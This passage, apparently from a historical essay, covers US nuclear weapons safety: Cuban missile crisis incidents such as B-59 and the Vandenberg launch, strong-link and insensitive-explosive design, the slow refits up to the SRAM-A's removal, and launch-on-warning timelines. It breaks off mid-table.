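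After February 1961, it was no longer reasonable to call the danger negligible. Sandia had reported that a bomb on airborne alert had gone through nearly its whole arming sequence with nobody at the controls. By the end of March, two armed bombers had crashed within three months. The government could have continued the flights but kept suspect bombs off them, as it did with the Mark 39 after Goldsboro, and demanded better evidence about the others. Instead, the command flew slightly more bombers in 1962 than in 1961.

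By the end of 1964, the airborne alert had lost most of its deterrent value. The command had 864 missiles on alert, and an attack that destroyed nearly all of them, the bombers on the ground and the submarines at sea was far beyond what Soviet planners could count on. Nine more bombers in the air made little difference. Faulty missiles were a real possibility, as the corroded Polaris warheads show, but the bombers on ground alert already provided a hedge against them without carrying nuclear weapons over Spanish villages. From then on, the flights were hard to justify even on what officials knew at the time.

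Less rivalry would have weakened the original case for airborne alert, but the flights could stop without the rivalry ending. The Soviet Union kept no bombers on alert. After Thule, the United States continued to keep armed bombers ready on the ground until September 1991, but did not routinely fly them during the last 23 years of the Cold War.

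## The Cuban missile crisis: what a full alert did to safety rules

In October 1962, after American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, the Strategic Air Command put almost its whole force on alert at once for the first time. It had already flown armed bombers on alert for several years. Kristensen and Norris (2012) write in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* that few people dispute the crisis was the closest the world has come to nuclear war.

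On October 22 President Kennedy announced that the missiles were in Cuba and that the Navy would block further deliveries. American forces went to DEFCON 3 on a five-step readiness scale, where 5 is normal. The Strategic Air Command then went to DEFCON 2, the last step before a decision to go to war. By October 24 it had 1,436 bombers and 145 missiles ready, with about 2,900 nuclear weapons, according to Burr, in *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis*. It kept about 65 armed bombers in the air, instead of the usual dozen, and stayed on high alert until November 24. If it flew at that rate throughout, it did more than five months' worth of ordinary airborne alert in one month. None of the five B-52 crashes of the 1960s happened in those weeks.

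### Armed fighters at unprepared airfields

Before Kennedy spoke on October 22, the Air Defense Command set aside a rule that allowed its interceptors to disperse with nuclear weapons only at a higher state of readiness. It sent 161 of these fighters, which were meant to shoot down Soviet bombers, to 16 other bases so that an attack could not catch them all at home. They carried nuclear rockets and missiles, the first time the command had ordered such a flight, according to its own historians (McMullen, Volan and colleagues, in *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*). A director of operations in the Pacific Northwest thought the order was a mistake because it broke the rule. His staff called headquarters to check, and headquarters repeated the order.

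Planners had expected the aircraft to stay away for a few hours, but many stayed away for about a month. At Hulman Field in Indiana, they were parked beside a main highway. On the first day, an F-106 landed there in a severe crosswind. Its braking parachute failed, and it hit the runway barrier, causing minor damage to the aircraft. It was presumably carrying a nuclear weapon, since the order covered all the dispersing aircraft. By November, crews were flying nuclear weapons between bases every day for maintenance.

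McMullen and colleagues admit that conditions at the Midwestern bases were "not conducive to safety", but call the safety record there excellent. Inspectors found no faults in how crews handled the weapons. The crews deserve credit for that, but one month without a nuclear accident is too short to show that the practice was safe.

The flights also suspended the two-person rule. Of the 161 aircraft, 95 were single-seat F-106As and F-102As. The command required two-man patrols around armed interceptors on the ground, but once these 95 took off, each pilot was alone with a nuclear weapon. The coded locks that Kennedy had approved in June were for weapons in Europe and nearby waters, not for the interceptors' weapons.

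Around midnight on October 25, a guard at the air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence. The alarm went out across the system. Pilots of a local squadron didn't recognize the klaxon signal and decided to send off their armed F-106s as a precaution. Officers cleared up the confusion and recalled the aircraft before any had left the ground. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* places the confusion over the signal at Volk Field in Wisconsin, where the same squadron had sent some of its aircraft.

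If the pilots had taken off, they would have found no Soviet bombers to shoot at. The more realistic dangers were a crash and an attack on an American aircraft. The Strategic Air Command had scattered its own bombers on October 23, which completely surprised the region's air defence division.

### Missiles in Montana and California

The first few Minuteman missiles, at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, went on alert during the crisis. Burr notes that contractors had to remain at the sites to keep the missiles ready. Fletcher's committee had called this stage, before a squadron was complete, extremely dangerous.

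*Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis* (Connor) reports Sagan's findings that officers at Malmstrom had "jerry-rigged" their missiles so that they could launch them immediately, without authorization from Washington, and that somebody altered the evidence when investigators looked into it after the crisis. So little of the squadron was finished that the check from a second launch centre was probably missing. In that case, only the discipline of a few officers prevented an unauthorized launch. Nobody is known to have tried one. The improvised changes could also have made an accidental launch more likely.

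At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, the Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of ten missiles set aside for tests. At four in the morning on October 26, the crew launched the tenth in a test scheduled before the crisis. Political leaders in Washington had given no further order, according to a passage from Sagan quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010). Sagan worried that Soviet intelligence might have learned about the warheads and mistaken the test for an attack.

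Much more would have had to go wrong for the launch to start a war. The missile carried no warhead and flew out over the Pacific, and the Soviet Union had no early-warning satellites to detect it. Soviet officers would have had to learn of the launch some other way and then treat a single missile as the start of a war. Still, the president's advisers were closely following the readiness of Soviet missiles in Cuba, and did not know that their own side was about to launch a missile.

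### The warning about Tampa

On October 28, radar operators in Moorestown, New Jersey, warned the North American air defence command that a missile from Cuba would hit Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. An operator had loaded a test tape simulating an attack from Cuba. A satellite appeared on the instruments while the tape was running, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa*. By Connor's account, the command discovered the error only when there was no explosion.

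The Air Force had hastily improvised its radar watch on Cuba. Time reported that the watch would have given most Strategic Air Command bases about 15 minutes' warning and the mid-Atlantic coast about five. A radar in Alabama being converted for the same watch did not start operating until October 30, so it could not be used to check the readings from the one in New Jersey.

A single missile aimed at Tampa would have been an unlikely way to begin a nuclear war, and no American force launched in response. The size of the alert may even have helped, because with dozens of armed bombers already in the air, commanders could risk waiting for an explosion before concluding that an attack had begun.

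### The stray U-2

On October 27 an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia. Blanton's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be* reports that fighters took off from Alaska to protect it, each carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles. The fighters probably carried these missiles because of the same alert that had put nuclear weapons on interceptors elsewhere. The U-2's pilot, Charles Maultsby, ran out of fuel and glided out of Soviet airspace before Soviet fighters could intercept him.

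If the two groups of fighters had met, an American pilot under attack might have had to decide for himself whether to use a nuclear weapon. His training and orders might well have stopped him, but he avoided that choice mainly because Maultsby left Soviet airspace in time. This makes the incident more worrying than the Vandenberg launch, where several protections remained and none depended on good timing.

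### Soviet warheads in Cuba

The Soviet force in Cuba also had 98 tactical nuclear warheads, for use against an invasion rather than American cities. Eighty were for cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles, 12 for short-range rockets, and six were aircraft bombs, according to the National Security Archive (2013). Soviet troops were still unloading some of them between October 26 and 28. American intelligence photographed a launcher for the rockets but thought it unlikely that they had nuclear warheads, and assumed the cruise missiles were conventional coastal defences.

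Only Moscow could order the use of the longer-range missiles, and as far as the Archive knows, commanders in Cuba couldn't fire them without codes from the Soviet Union. The commanders could physically fire the tactical weapons, but whether they had the authority to do so is disputed.

In September 1962 the Soviet defence ministry drafted an order that would have let General Issa Pliyev, the commander in Cuba, use these weapons against an American attack if he could not reach Moscow. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it, but General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the planners of the deployment, said in 1992 that commanders had received the same instructions orally. The Los Angeles Times (1992) went further in its report on the conference where he spoke, saying that use was "solely at the discretion" of Pliyev. Some historians believe that Pliyev never had this authority, and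 note that the warheads were stored away from the missiles.

On October 22 Malinovsky told Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion, but without the nuclear warheads. On October 27 Moscow categorically forbade him to use tactical nuclear weapons without its order. The National Security Archive reads the October 27 telegram as a sign that commanders thought they already had permission to use the weapons, and concludes that they would "most definitely" have fired them in a first salvo if American troops had landed.

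That claim is too confident, because the telegram was also a clear order not to fire. But an invasion might have cut Pliyev off from Moscow, and Soviet troops about to be overrun would have had nuclear weapons they could fire without a code. Kennedy's decision not to invade was the best protection against their use, and he made it without knowing about the warheads.

### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines had sailed for Cuba on October 1, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. On October 27, American destroyers trapped one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. The temperature inside had reached about 50 degrees Celsius and the air was foul. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not contact Moscow.

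Witnesses disagree about much of the incident, and none of the known testimony describes a vote on whether to fire the torpedo. In the popular version, which Arms Control Wonk repeats, three officers voted, and the one who voted no was Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who happened to be aboard.

Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on B-59, gave the most dramatic account, printed in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002). Orlov said that Savitsky lost his temper while the submarine was underwater, ordered the crew to assemble the nuclear torpedo and shouted that they would sink the Americans. He said Savitsky then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface.

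Arkhipov's only known public account is a 1997 talk, translated as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. He said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when a low-flying American plane blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights and fired its cannon. Savitsky, the captain, was too dazzled to give orders, and by the time he could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past them. Without that delay, Arkhipov said, Savitsky might have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and everybody aboard would then have believed they were at war. Arkhipov did not mention his own role or say that B-59 had a nuclear torpedo.

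Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines and heard the story second-hand, told the National Security Archive in 2012 that Savitsky had ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. In his account, a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the torpedo officer.

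Two more officers from B-59, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, said that Savitsky had called for the torpedo. The Archive cites them to support the conning tower story, but Peace News reads them as agreeing with Orlov that Savitsky gave the order while the submarine was submerged.

Arkhipov's silence about the incident is weak evidence that nothing happened. He was angry about a newspaper story on it, which he saw as an attack on the Soviet armed forces, and the brigade's draft report of December 1962 had also left the incident out. Savitsky probably did call for the torpedo, either below deck or on his way there, and Arkhipov probably helped change his mind. The details of their conversation are much less certain.

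Savitsky's order alone would not have fired the torpedo, because the crew still had to prepare it and other officers could object. On another of the submarines, a security officer told the captain, Nikolai Shumkov, that the torpedo could not be armed without permission from headquarters, according to the National Security Archive. B-59 was out of contact with Moscow, so such a rule would have prevented a launch there if the crew obeyed it.

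### How close to catastrophe

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, only one or two things went wrong in most past nuclear incidents, and many posed no serious risk in themselves. The Duluth alarm, the Vandenberg test and the Tampa warning fit that description. But the organization adds that the pressure and confusion of a crisis can weaken the remaining safeguards.

On October 27, for example, the day that B-59 surfaced and Maultsby strayed over Siberia, a Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. If leaders had heard that evening of a nuclear explosion at sea, they would have been much more likely to believe that war had begun than a month earlier. Counting the barriers in each incident separately therefore understates the danger. This does not mean that war was likely, because several people, from an operations director in the Northwest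 to Arkhipov, stopped to question what they had been told or thought they had seen.

The danger also made leaders more careful. Arkhipov quoted Robert Kennedy's recollection that the president had asked whether they could avoid a first clash with a Russian submarine. On October 27, Soviet leaders forbade Pliyev to use tactical nuclear weapons without their order. In November, after Fidel Castro ordered his gunners to fire on American aircraft, the Soviet envoy to Cuba, Anastas Mikoyan, gave up a plan to hand those weapons to the Cubans. Mikoyan told Castro that an "unpublished law" forbade the transfer. He had probably invented the law, but the National Security Archive thinks it set a precedent for Soviet policy.

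Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the service's bombers and missiles today, credits the Strategic Air Command with helping to keep the crisis from escalating. The alert may well have made Khrushchev more cautious, but he also faced much stronger American conventional forces around Cuba, so it is hard to tell how much difference the alert made.

After the crisis, the air defence command changed the klaxons at Duluth, and the two governments set up a hotline in 1963. The locks for Europe also became more urgent that year, but Kennedy had approved them before the crisis, and officials put off a decision on a similar lock for Minuteman. They may not have known what had happened at Malmstrom. The B-59 story stayed secret until 1995, so it could not influence any Cold War safeguard.

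With less rivalry there might have been no missiles in Cuba and no alert, but some of the risks were avoidable even during the crisis. The general commanding American air defences ordered the fighters he sent to Florida to carry conventional weapons, even though that was where a clash with Cuban or Soviet aircraft was most likely. He could have considered the same restriction for the fighters in Alaska.

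## Strong links, weak links and insensitive explosives: safer designs and slow refits

When an aircraft carrying Mark 39 hydrogen bombs broke up at Goldsboro in 1961, a single low-voltage switch prevented one of them from exploding. Engineers at Sandia had disagreed in 1955 about whether bombs needed a second safety switch. Don Cotter, who led one bomb project, wanted one in the low-voltage part of the arming circuit and another in the high-voltage part. Lee Hollingsworth, whose projects included the Mark 39, thought the low-voltage switch was enough. According to Stevens, they never settled the matter, so Sandia built some bombs with both switches and some with only the low-voltage one.

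When a high-voltage switch developed technical problems, Robert Poole, Sandia's vice president for development, made it clear that the problems must not delay delivery. Stevens took this to mean that Poole would have given up some safety to stay on schedule. The engineers fixed the switch in time, so Poole never had to choose between safety and the schedule.

### Switches that sense a flight

In 1958 Sandia had seven months to develop the electrical system of the W49, a warhead for the first American long-range missiles. Robert Peurifoy led the work, with Stevens as his project engineer. They left out a safety switch because they believed the warhead would be inert until it received two separate 28-volt signals in flight. Air Force safety reviewers pointed out that anyone who understood the circuits could detonate the warhead with a little equipment and time. They concluded that the Air Force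 would have to rely mainly on guards to prevent this.

Peurifoy wanted a technical safeguard as well. He put a pair of switches, of a type Sandia was developing for a bomb, in the W49's arming circuit. A weight inside each switch closed it only when the warhead went through the forces of a real flight. By August 1959, Sandia had kits ready for the Air Force to add these switches, called environmental sensing devices.

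The engineers were thinking mainly of honest mistakes. John Foster, a director of the Livermore laboratory, once saw a technician at a military site probing a warhead's connector with an electrical meter, apparently without permission. A device that sensed acceleration would block a stray current from the meter, because a warhead on a workbench is not accelerating.

The Army objected to Sandia's switches. Its own equipment used the deceleration of re-entry to arm the warhead, and one of its officers argued that the switches might interfere at the critical moment. Sandia had no time to argue at length, so its engineers turned the switches around to respond to the launch instead. Stevens writes that the Army never accepted the need for the switches.

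A sensing device works only if conditions in an accident differ from those in flight. This is a fairly safe assumption for a missile warhead, since a fire or a fall from a truck doesn't produce the sustained acceleration of a rocket. Goldsboro showed that it isn't safe for a bomb. A sensing device also blocks only the current that runs through it, and in a damaged warhead, current might reach the detonators another way.

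### One in a million of what?

In 1967 a typical military requirement limited the chance of a nuclear explosion from a failed component to one in a million. Carl Walske at the Pentagon noticed that it did not specify a unit. If each weapon carried that risk, a stockpile of 10,000 weapons carried a total risk of about one in a hundred, and the United States had about three times that many weapons. Sandia's engineers told Walske they had meant one in a million for each weapon in an accident.

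Walske's letter of March 14, 1968, set separate limits for different conditions:

- In normal storage and operation, the chance of a premature nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime.
- In an accident or other abnormal conditions before launch, it must not exceed one in a million for each warhead exposed.
- After launch, but before the final arming signal, it must not exceed one in 10,000.

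Under the first limit, 10,000 warheads would together carry a risk of about one in 100,000, which Stevens calls probably acceptable. The total risk allowed under the second limit grows with the number of accidents. If a hundred warheads were in serious accidents, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion could be as high as one in 10,000.

Testing alone could not confirm these limits. To be 95 percent confident that the chance was below one in a million, engineers would have to put about three million warheads through accidents without a single nuclear explosion. Walske told the Atomic Energy Commission that he did not expect the new limits to make weapons slower or more expensive to develop, so he probably did not think they would require a new kind of warhead.

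### An imaginary stove

Some people at Sandia thought the laboratory had neglected safety. Tom Brumleve, an engineer at its Livermore branch, wrote a memo, "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", pointing out that Sandia had far more people assessing reliability than safety. Managers recalled the memo and kept one copy on file. But they invited Brumleve to a safety review in February 1968, and that July they put Stevens in charge of a new safety department. Stevens recalls that his group was supposed to improve safety by orders of magnitude or go back to ordinary development work.

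The group first tried to calculate what could go wrong. To avoid secrecy rules, the engineers drew the circuit of an imaginary electric stove with switches like those in early warheads, and called the project Hotpoint. They used a computer program to look for combinations of faults that could turn the stove on. Even this simple circuit had far too many combinations to examine.

Laboratory tests made prediction look even harder. Engineers had assumed that plastic would insulate the wires on a circuit board, but when Stan Spray and his colleagues heated the boards, the plastic charred and began to conduct electricity. After a fire, the circuit might no longer match its drawing. In 1972 these findings led Sandia to call for halting production of the W72, a warhead for the Walleye glide bomb, and recalling the few finished units. Engineers added fuses before production resumed.

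By then the group had stopped trying to predict everything that might happen in an accident. Instead, it designed a few parts that would behave predictably and arranged them so that damage elsewhere in the warhead would matter much less.

### Strong links and weak links

The first step is to put the electrical parts essential for detonation in an "exclusion region", a space inside cases and barriers that keep out stray electricity. Arming power can enter only through small openings, each covered by a strong link, a tough switch that is supposed to stay open in a crash or fire.

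The strong link also has to be hard to close by accident. A stray 28-volt current could have moved the switch at Goldsboro. Peurifoy favoured switches that would respond only to a special signal. Between 1968 and 1970, a project to design a "super-safe" bomb produced a switch that needed a particular series of electrical pulses. Wires touching in a wreck might deliver 28 volts but are very unlikely to produce that series.

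This signal only has to differ from anything an accident might produce, so it does not have to be secret, unlike the code for a permissive action link.

A long, hot fire could eventually destroy the strong links and the barriers. Designers therefore include weak links, such as capacitors that the warhead needs to detonate but that fail permanently at a lower temperature than the strong links. The weak links should disable the warhead before the fire opens a path for stray electricity. This works only if they heat up along with the strong links, because a fire that reached only the strong links might destroy those first.

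*Nuclear Warhead Safety*, a review of the stockpile for Congress by the physicists Drell, Foster and Townes (1990), reports that tests and analyses gave engineers confidence that a single strong link had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. If two links each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million, which just meets Walske's limit for accidents.

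As with two launch officers, the result depends on the links failing independently. Suppose, for illustration, that in one percent of the cases where a link fails, the same cause defeats the other link too. The chance of losing both is then at least one in a thousand times one in a hundred, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the limit. The design would stay within the limit only if shared causes accounted for well under one in a thousand link failures.

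This is partly why the two strong links respond to different things. One needs a coded input from an operator, and the other the conditions of a proper flight. A bomb falling from a broken aircraft might still satisfy the flight link, leaving only the coded link to prevent arming. Weak links would help in a fire, but perhaps not if the bomb simply fell.

Stevens distrusted this kind of multiplication. In the 1960s, someone had accepted a one-in-a-thousand chance of a nuclear yield if the explosive went off at a certain point, reasoning that an accident had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting it off there. Stevens thought that multiplying estimates hid the errors in each one. His group preferred to put a part on the table, predict how it would behave in a fire and invite sceptics to prove them wrong. Drell and colleagues agreed that nobody could confirm odds of one in a million for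 every contingency, but they thought calculations helped to find the largest risks. The claim that strong links make accidents predictable is therefore more convincing than any particular figure for the odds.

The same research exposed faults in other systems. In 1972 the Army's safety committee found that Safeguard, a system of missiles for shooting down Soviet warheads, did not meet the safety standard. Jack Hickman, a Sandia engineer, then discovered that a short circuit from a large generator could burn through a safety switch on Safeguard's Sprint missile and set off its launch functions. The Army corrected this and other faults but could not correct all of them before the system was due to enter service, so it ruled that crews would not connect the warhead until they were about to lower the missile into its silo. The rule made operations harder but restored some of the protection that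 designers had given up by adopting the sealed pit.

### An explosive that survives a crash

Strong links cannot stop a fire or an impact from setting off the high explosive directly, as happened at Palomares and Thule. The super-safe bomb project tried to protect the explosive with a stronger case and thermal insulation, but the bomb would have been several inches wider and proportionally heavier. In April 1972 a group from Sandia and Los Alamos recommended an explosive that was much harder to detonate.

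Drell and colleagues compare the two kinds:

| | Conventional explosive | Insensitive high explosive |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest charge that will set it off | About a thousandth of an ounce | More than 4 ounces |
| Diameter below which a detonation dies out | About 0.1 inch | 0.5 inch |
| Shock pressure needed | About 20 kilobars | About 90 kilobars |
| Impact speed needed | About 100 miles an hour | 1,200 to 1,300 miles an hour |

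Many aircraft crashes fall between the two impact speeds, so the choice of explosive could decide whether a crash scattered plutonium. But the insensitive explosive contains only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so designers must either use about 50 percent more of it by weight, which makes the warhead larger, or accept a lower yield. The explosive was especially hard to fit into nuclear artillery shells, which had to fit a barrel 155 millimetres or 8 inches wide.

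A fire can also melt the plutonium without detonating the high explosive. A fire-resistant pit is designed to hold the molten metal for several hours in burning aircraft fuel, at around 1,000 degrees Celsius. It might fail in the greater heat of burning rocket propellant, and it would certainly fail if the high explosive detonated, so it is useful mainly in warheads that already have insensitive explosive. Preventing a detonation matters more, since Drell and colleagues estimate that one in a typical weapon could contaminate about 100 square kilometres, compared with about one for a fire.

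### The Fowler letter

Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973 and began a review of the stockpile. He later said reading the accident reports "scared the hell out of me". By the end of the year he had concluded that many of the bombs and missiles aboard aircraft on alert were too dangerous, because their designers had not understood what happened to circuits in a fire. He wanted to refit them with strong and weak links.

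On February 1, 1974, Sandia's senior managers heard Peurifoy's proposal. Two vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, opposed it, arguing that a refit would suggest Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would do more good in research. In April Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, took their case to General Ernest Graves, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's military programme. Graves listened but did not commit himself.

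Fowler put the warning in a letter on November 15. He called for the government to retire or refit seven types of aircraft weapon over the next ten years and replace four others with newer designs. Until then, he wanted the secretary of defense to know about the risk and the Air Force to keep these weapons on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

Graves and Don Cotter, by then a senior Pentagon official, came to Sandia to see circuit boards that Spray's team had burned and crushed. Cotter had argued for two safety switches and for sensing devices in the 1950s, but according to Stevens, he and Graves were now so angry that their comments "defied reason". Stevens gives no details and was not neutral, since his department had done the tests. Soon afterwards, Cotter's executive secretary, Colonel Richard Brodie, did make insensitive explosive mandatory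 in the B77, the only new weapon then in development.

The government responded to the letter with a study of the whole stockpile. Stevens describes most of the official response as delay, but he praises the technical quality of this study, which gave the services a common way of rating each weapon. The study may well have been necessary before anyone could decide which weapons to fix first. The years that followed are harder to justify. The government began a Stockpile Improvement Program, and in 1985 a presidential task group was dismayed that carrying it out had taken more than five years.

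New weapons were easier to improve than old ones. Peurifoy could insist on strong links in his own organization's new designs. He noted that the Air Force supported the new devices as long as it did not have to modify its aircraft, give crews extra tasks or pay for the work. Peurifoy dated the first weapon with strong links, a new version of the B61 bomb, to 1976, while Drell and colleagues date the first such weapons to 1977. Insensitive explosive followed in 1979. Peurifoy and his colleagues kept giving briefings on the older weapons, and by 1990 about 5,000 people had attended one.

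### Grand Forks and Damascus

Two accidents within a week supported Peurifoy's argument. On September 15, 1980, a B-52 on alert at Grand Forks, North Dakota, caught fire with twelve nuclear weapons aboard. The wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. Three days later, a Titan II missile leaked fuel in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas. The missile exploded early the next morning, killing one airman and injuring 21 other people. The explosion threw the missile's nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate.

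Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, told a closed Senate hearing in 1988 that Grand Forks could probably have been worse than Chernobyl if the wind had blown the other way. He was probably exaggerating, unless he meant a nuclear explosion. Drell and colleagues estimated that even conventional explosions in all twelve weapons would have contaminated perhaps 1,200 square kilometres, much less than the reactor accident did. But Grand Forks showed that ending airborne alert had removed only part of the danger, because the Air Force still parked fuelled bombers on runways with old weapons aboard.

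### Taking the SRAM-A off alert

By the late 1980s, Peurifoy worried most about the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers. Its W69 warhead had no strong links. Drell and colleagues describe how a bomber carrying the missile might catch fire when its crew started the engines in a drill, or how another aircraft might crash into it while taking off or landing at the same base. Either accident could scatter plutonium or possibly cause a nuclear explosion.

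In February 1988 Peurifoy invited the senior officials who oversaw nuclear weapons to a briefing at Sandia. He got no reply. The following year, Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, wrote about the problem to Troy Wade, who was in charge of weapons at the Department of Energy, which had taken over the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work. Welber had softened the letter and decided not to send it to anyone higher because he wanted to stay on good terms with Wade's office. Wade did not answer either.

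Peurifoy got his chance in April 1989, when Senator John Glenn visited Sandia and heard his briefing. Glenn was about to travel with the new secretary of energy, James Watkins, and offered to discuss the problem with him. Watkins then raised it with Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense. The Pentagon still wanted a study to quantify the risk, though Sandia's engineers had argued for years that nobody could calculate what such old circuits would do in a fire.

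In the spring of 1990, the directors of the three weapons laboratories told Congress they were concerned about the missile. The Washington Post reported in May that the Pentagon had decided to keep it on alert, but Cheney took it off alert on June 8. The study, which came out in July, confirmed that the missile was not safe enough, and Cheney made his order permanent in December, more than 15 years after Fowler's letter.

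The Air Force had some reason to think the problem was shrinking. Gordon Moe, who led a critical review of weapons safety in 1988, recalled the Air Force arguing that better fire control had made another accident like the one at Grand Forks unlikely and that the remaining old weapons would soon leave service. Neither argument explains why the missiles had to stay on the bombers in the meantime, since the United States had other weapons on alert and Cheney was able to remove the missiles in a day.

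Rivalry probably did most harm by making new weapons the priority. Each new design was a chance to add strong links, but it was also an excuse to leave its predecessor alone until the replacement arrived. The Cold War may also have delayed the refits more directly, since Cheney acted just as it was ending, and losing some alert weapons certainly mattered less in 1990 than in 1974. But Watkins, Congress and the newspapers were all pressing him at the same time, and the people who fought for the refits mention the Soviet Union less often in their accounts than money, embarrassment and resentment of outside advice.

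Drell and colleagues found that at the start of 1990 only 52 percent of American warheads had strong and weak links, and 25 percent had insensitive explosive. They saw no technical reason to delay the refits. They also thought it was not enough to take a weapon off alert and keep it in reserve, because crews would bring it out again in a crisis, when an accident was more likely and would do the most harm.

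They also reported that new simulations indicated some warheads were more likely to produce an unintended nuclear explosion than anyone had thought. Over the previous three years, faster computers had allowed the laboratories to simulate accidental detonations in three dimensions rather than two. The government had already modified some artillery shells because of safety concerns.

### The Navy's choice for Trident

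The W88 warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile was a new design, so making it safer did not require paying for a refit. In 1983, the Navy chose conventional explosive for it, although government policy by then called for insensitive explosive in new weapons unless a weapon's military requirements ruled it out.

The Navy wanted the missile to carry eight warheads to its maximum range. To use insensitive explosive, it would have had to accept a modest cut in the yield of each warhead, give up perhaps 10 percent of the range, or carry seven warheads instead of eight. A shorter range would have meant fewer targets within reach or a smaller area of ocean for the submarines to hide in. The Navy also thought the safer explosive would make very little difference, because its missiles were kept at sea or at isolated bases, far from aircraft fires and most people.

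This reasoning was sound about aircraft accidents, but the missile's design created another danger. To fit a long-range missile into a submarine, designers had placed the warheads in a ring around the third-stage rocket motor, which used a high-energy propellant. If somebody dropped the missile while loading it, the propellant might detonate and drive fragments of the motor into the warheads at several points at once. The one-point standard did not cover that kind of accident. A safer propellant for the third stage would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4 percent.

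Drell and colleagues thought the country should reconsider. The factory that made the pits had shut down, so the government could have used the pause to redesign the warhead. They also pointed out that arms control might soon reduce the number of warheads on each missile, and a Trident II carrying fewer warheads could have all the safety features and still fly farther than the existing version. The trade-off between safety and range was severe only as long as the Navy wanted eight large warheads on every missile, a requirement that came directly from the competition with the Soviet Union.

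The Navy kept the W88 as it was. This decision is easier to defend than the long delay over the SRAM-A, because the less safe design gave the Navy a definite benefit and Navy warheads faced fewer hazards. But the alternative would have required only a modest sacrifice, since even with one fewer warhead per missile, each submarine would still have carried enough weapons to destroy a large country.

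Peurifoy wrote in 2012 that every type of warhead and bomb in the American inventory met Walske's limits on accidental nuclear explosions. As far as is publicly known, the roughly 3,700 warheads in the stockpile in 2025 and 2026 still meet them. The limits do not cover accidents that scatter plutonium, for which Peurifoy said the Pentagon still had no numerical standard. The W88 and the older W76 remain in service on Trident submarines, and both still contain conventional high explosive.

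## False alarms and the readiness to launch on warning

The danger that a leader would order a nuclear strike because of a false warning grew in the 1970s, as both rivals prepared to fire their land-based missiles before the other side's warheads could reach them. Barrett's RAND paper *False Alarms, True Dangers?* calls a war that starts from such a mistake "inadvertent".

### Why fixed silos put leaders in a hurry

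A silo is a concrete shaft that can protect a missile from a nuclear explosion some distance away, but it cannot move, and satellites can photograph it. Early missiles were too inaccurate to destroy many silos. Then guidance improved, and designers put several warheads on one missile, each with its own target. If an attacker aimed two warheads at each silo, one missile carrying ten could destroy five of the other side's silos, so whoever fired first might gain a large advantage.

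A government that feared such an attack could plan to ride it out and then retaliate with whatever survived, such as missiles on submarines. Or it could plan to launch on warning, firing after its sensors detected the attack but before any warhead landed. "Launch under attack" usually means waiting for stronger evidence, such as confirmation from a second kind of sensor or the first explosions. But the terms overlap, and *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) uses "launch under attack" for retaliation before anyone has confirmed a nuclear explosion on home soil, which is nearly the same as launch on warning.

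The United States added a launch-under-attack option to its war plans in the late 1970s, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Blair thought this weakened an older safeguard, the need to confirm that a Soviet attack was in progress or had already happened. The Soviet Union had even more reason to fire early, since it relied mainly on land-based missiles and kept few of its submarines at sea.

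### Thirty minutes at most

A missile fired from the Soviet Union would have taken about half an hour to reach the United States. The sensor times below come from the Archive and from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators. The times after minute 15 are rough estimates that assume the president waits for radar confirmation.

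| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Soviet missiles leave their silos |
| Up to 5 | American satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines |
| 5 to 15 | Officers compare the data and bring in their superiors |
| About 15 | Radars in the far north detect the approaching warheads |
| 15 to 22 | The president has three to seven minutes to decide |
| 22 to 26 | Officers send the order, and crews check it and turn their keys |
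| About 28 | Last chance to get missiles clear of their silos |
| 30 | The first warheads land |

A president could gain about ten minutes by acting on the satellite data alone, but would lose the important check that radar provides. Satellites detect heat and radars track solid objects, so a natural event that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other.

Submarine missiles would leave much less time. In the 1960s American radars could give only three to seven minutes' warning of a launch near the coast. Hart and Goldwater pointed out that submarine missiles could destroy many sensors and command posts before the longer-range missiles arrived. An enemy planning a surprise attack would probably use them this way, so the full half hour might never be available.

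### Thousands of conferences

When the sensors picked up something doubtful, duty officers at four command posts discussed it in a "missile display conference". If the threat seemed possible, they called a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The last step was a missile attack conference with the president. Hart and Goldwater counted how often this happened:

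| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
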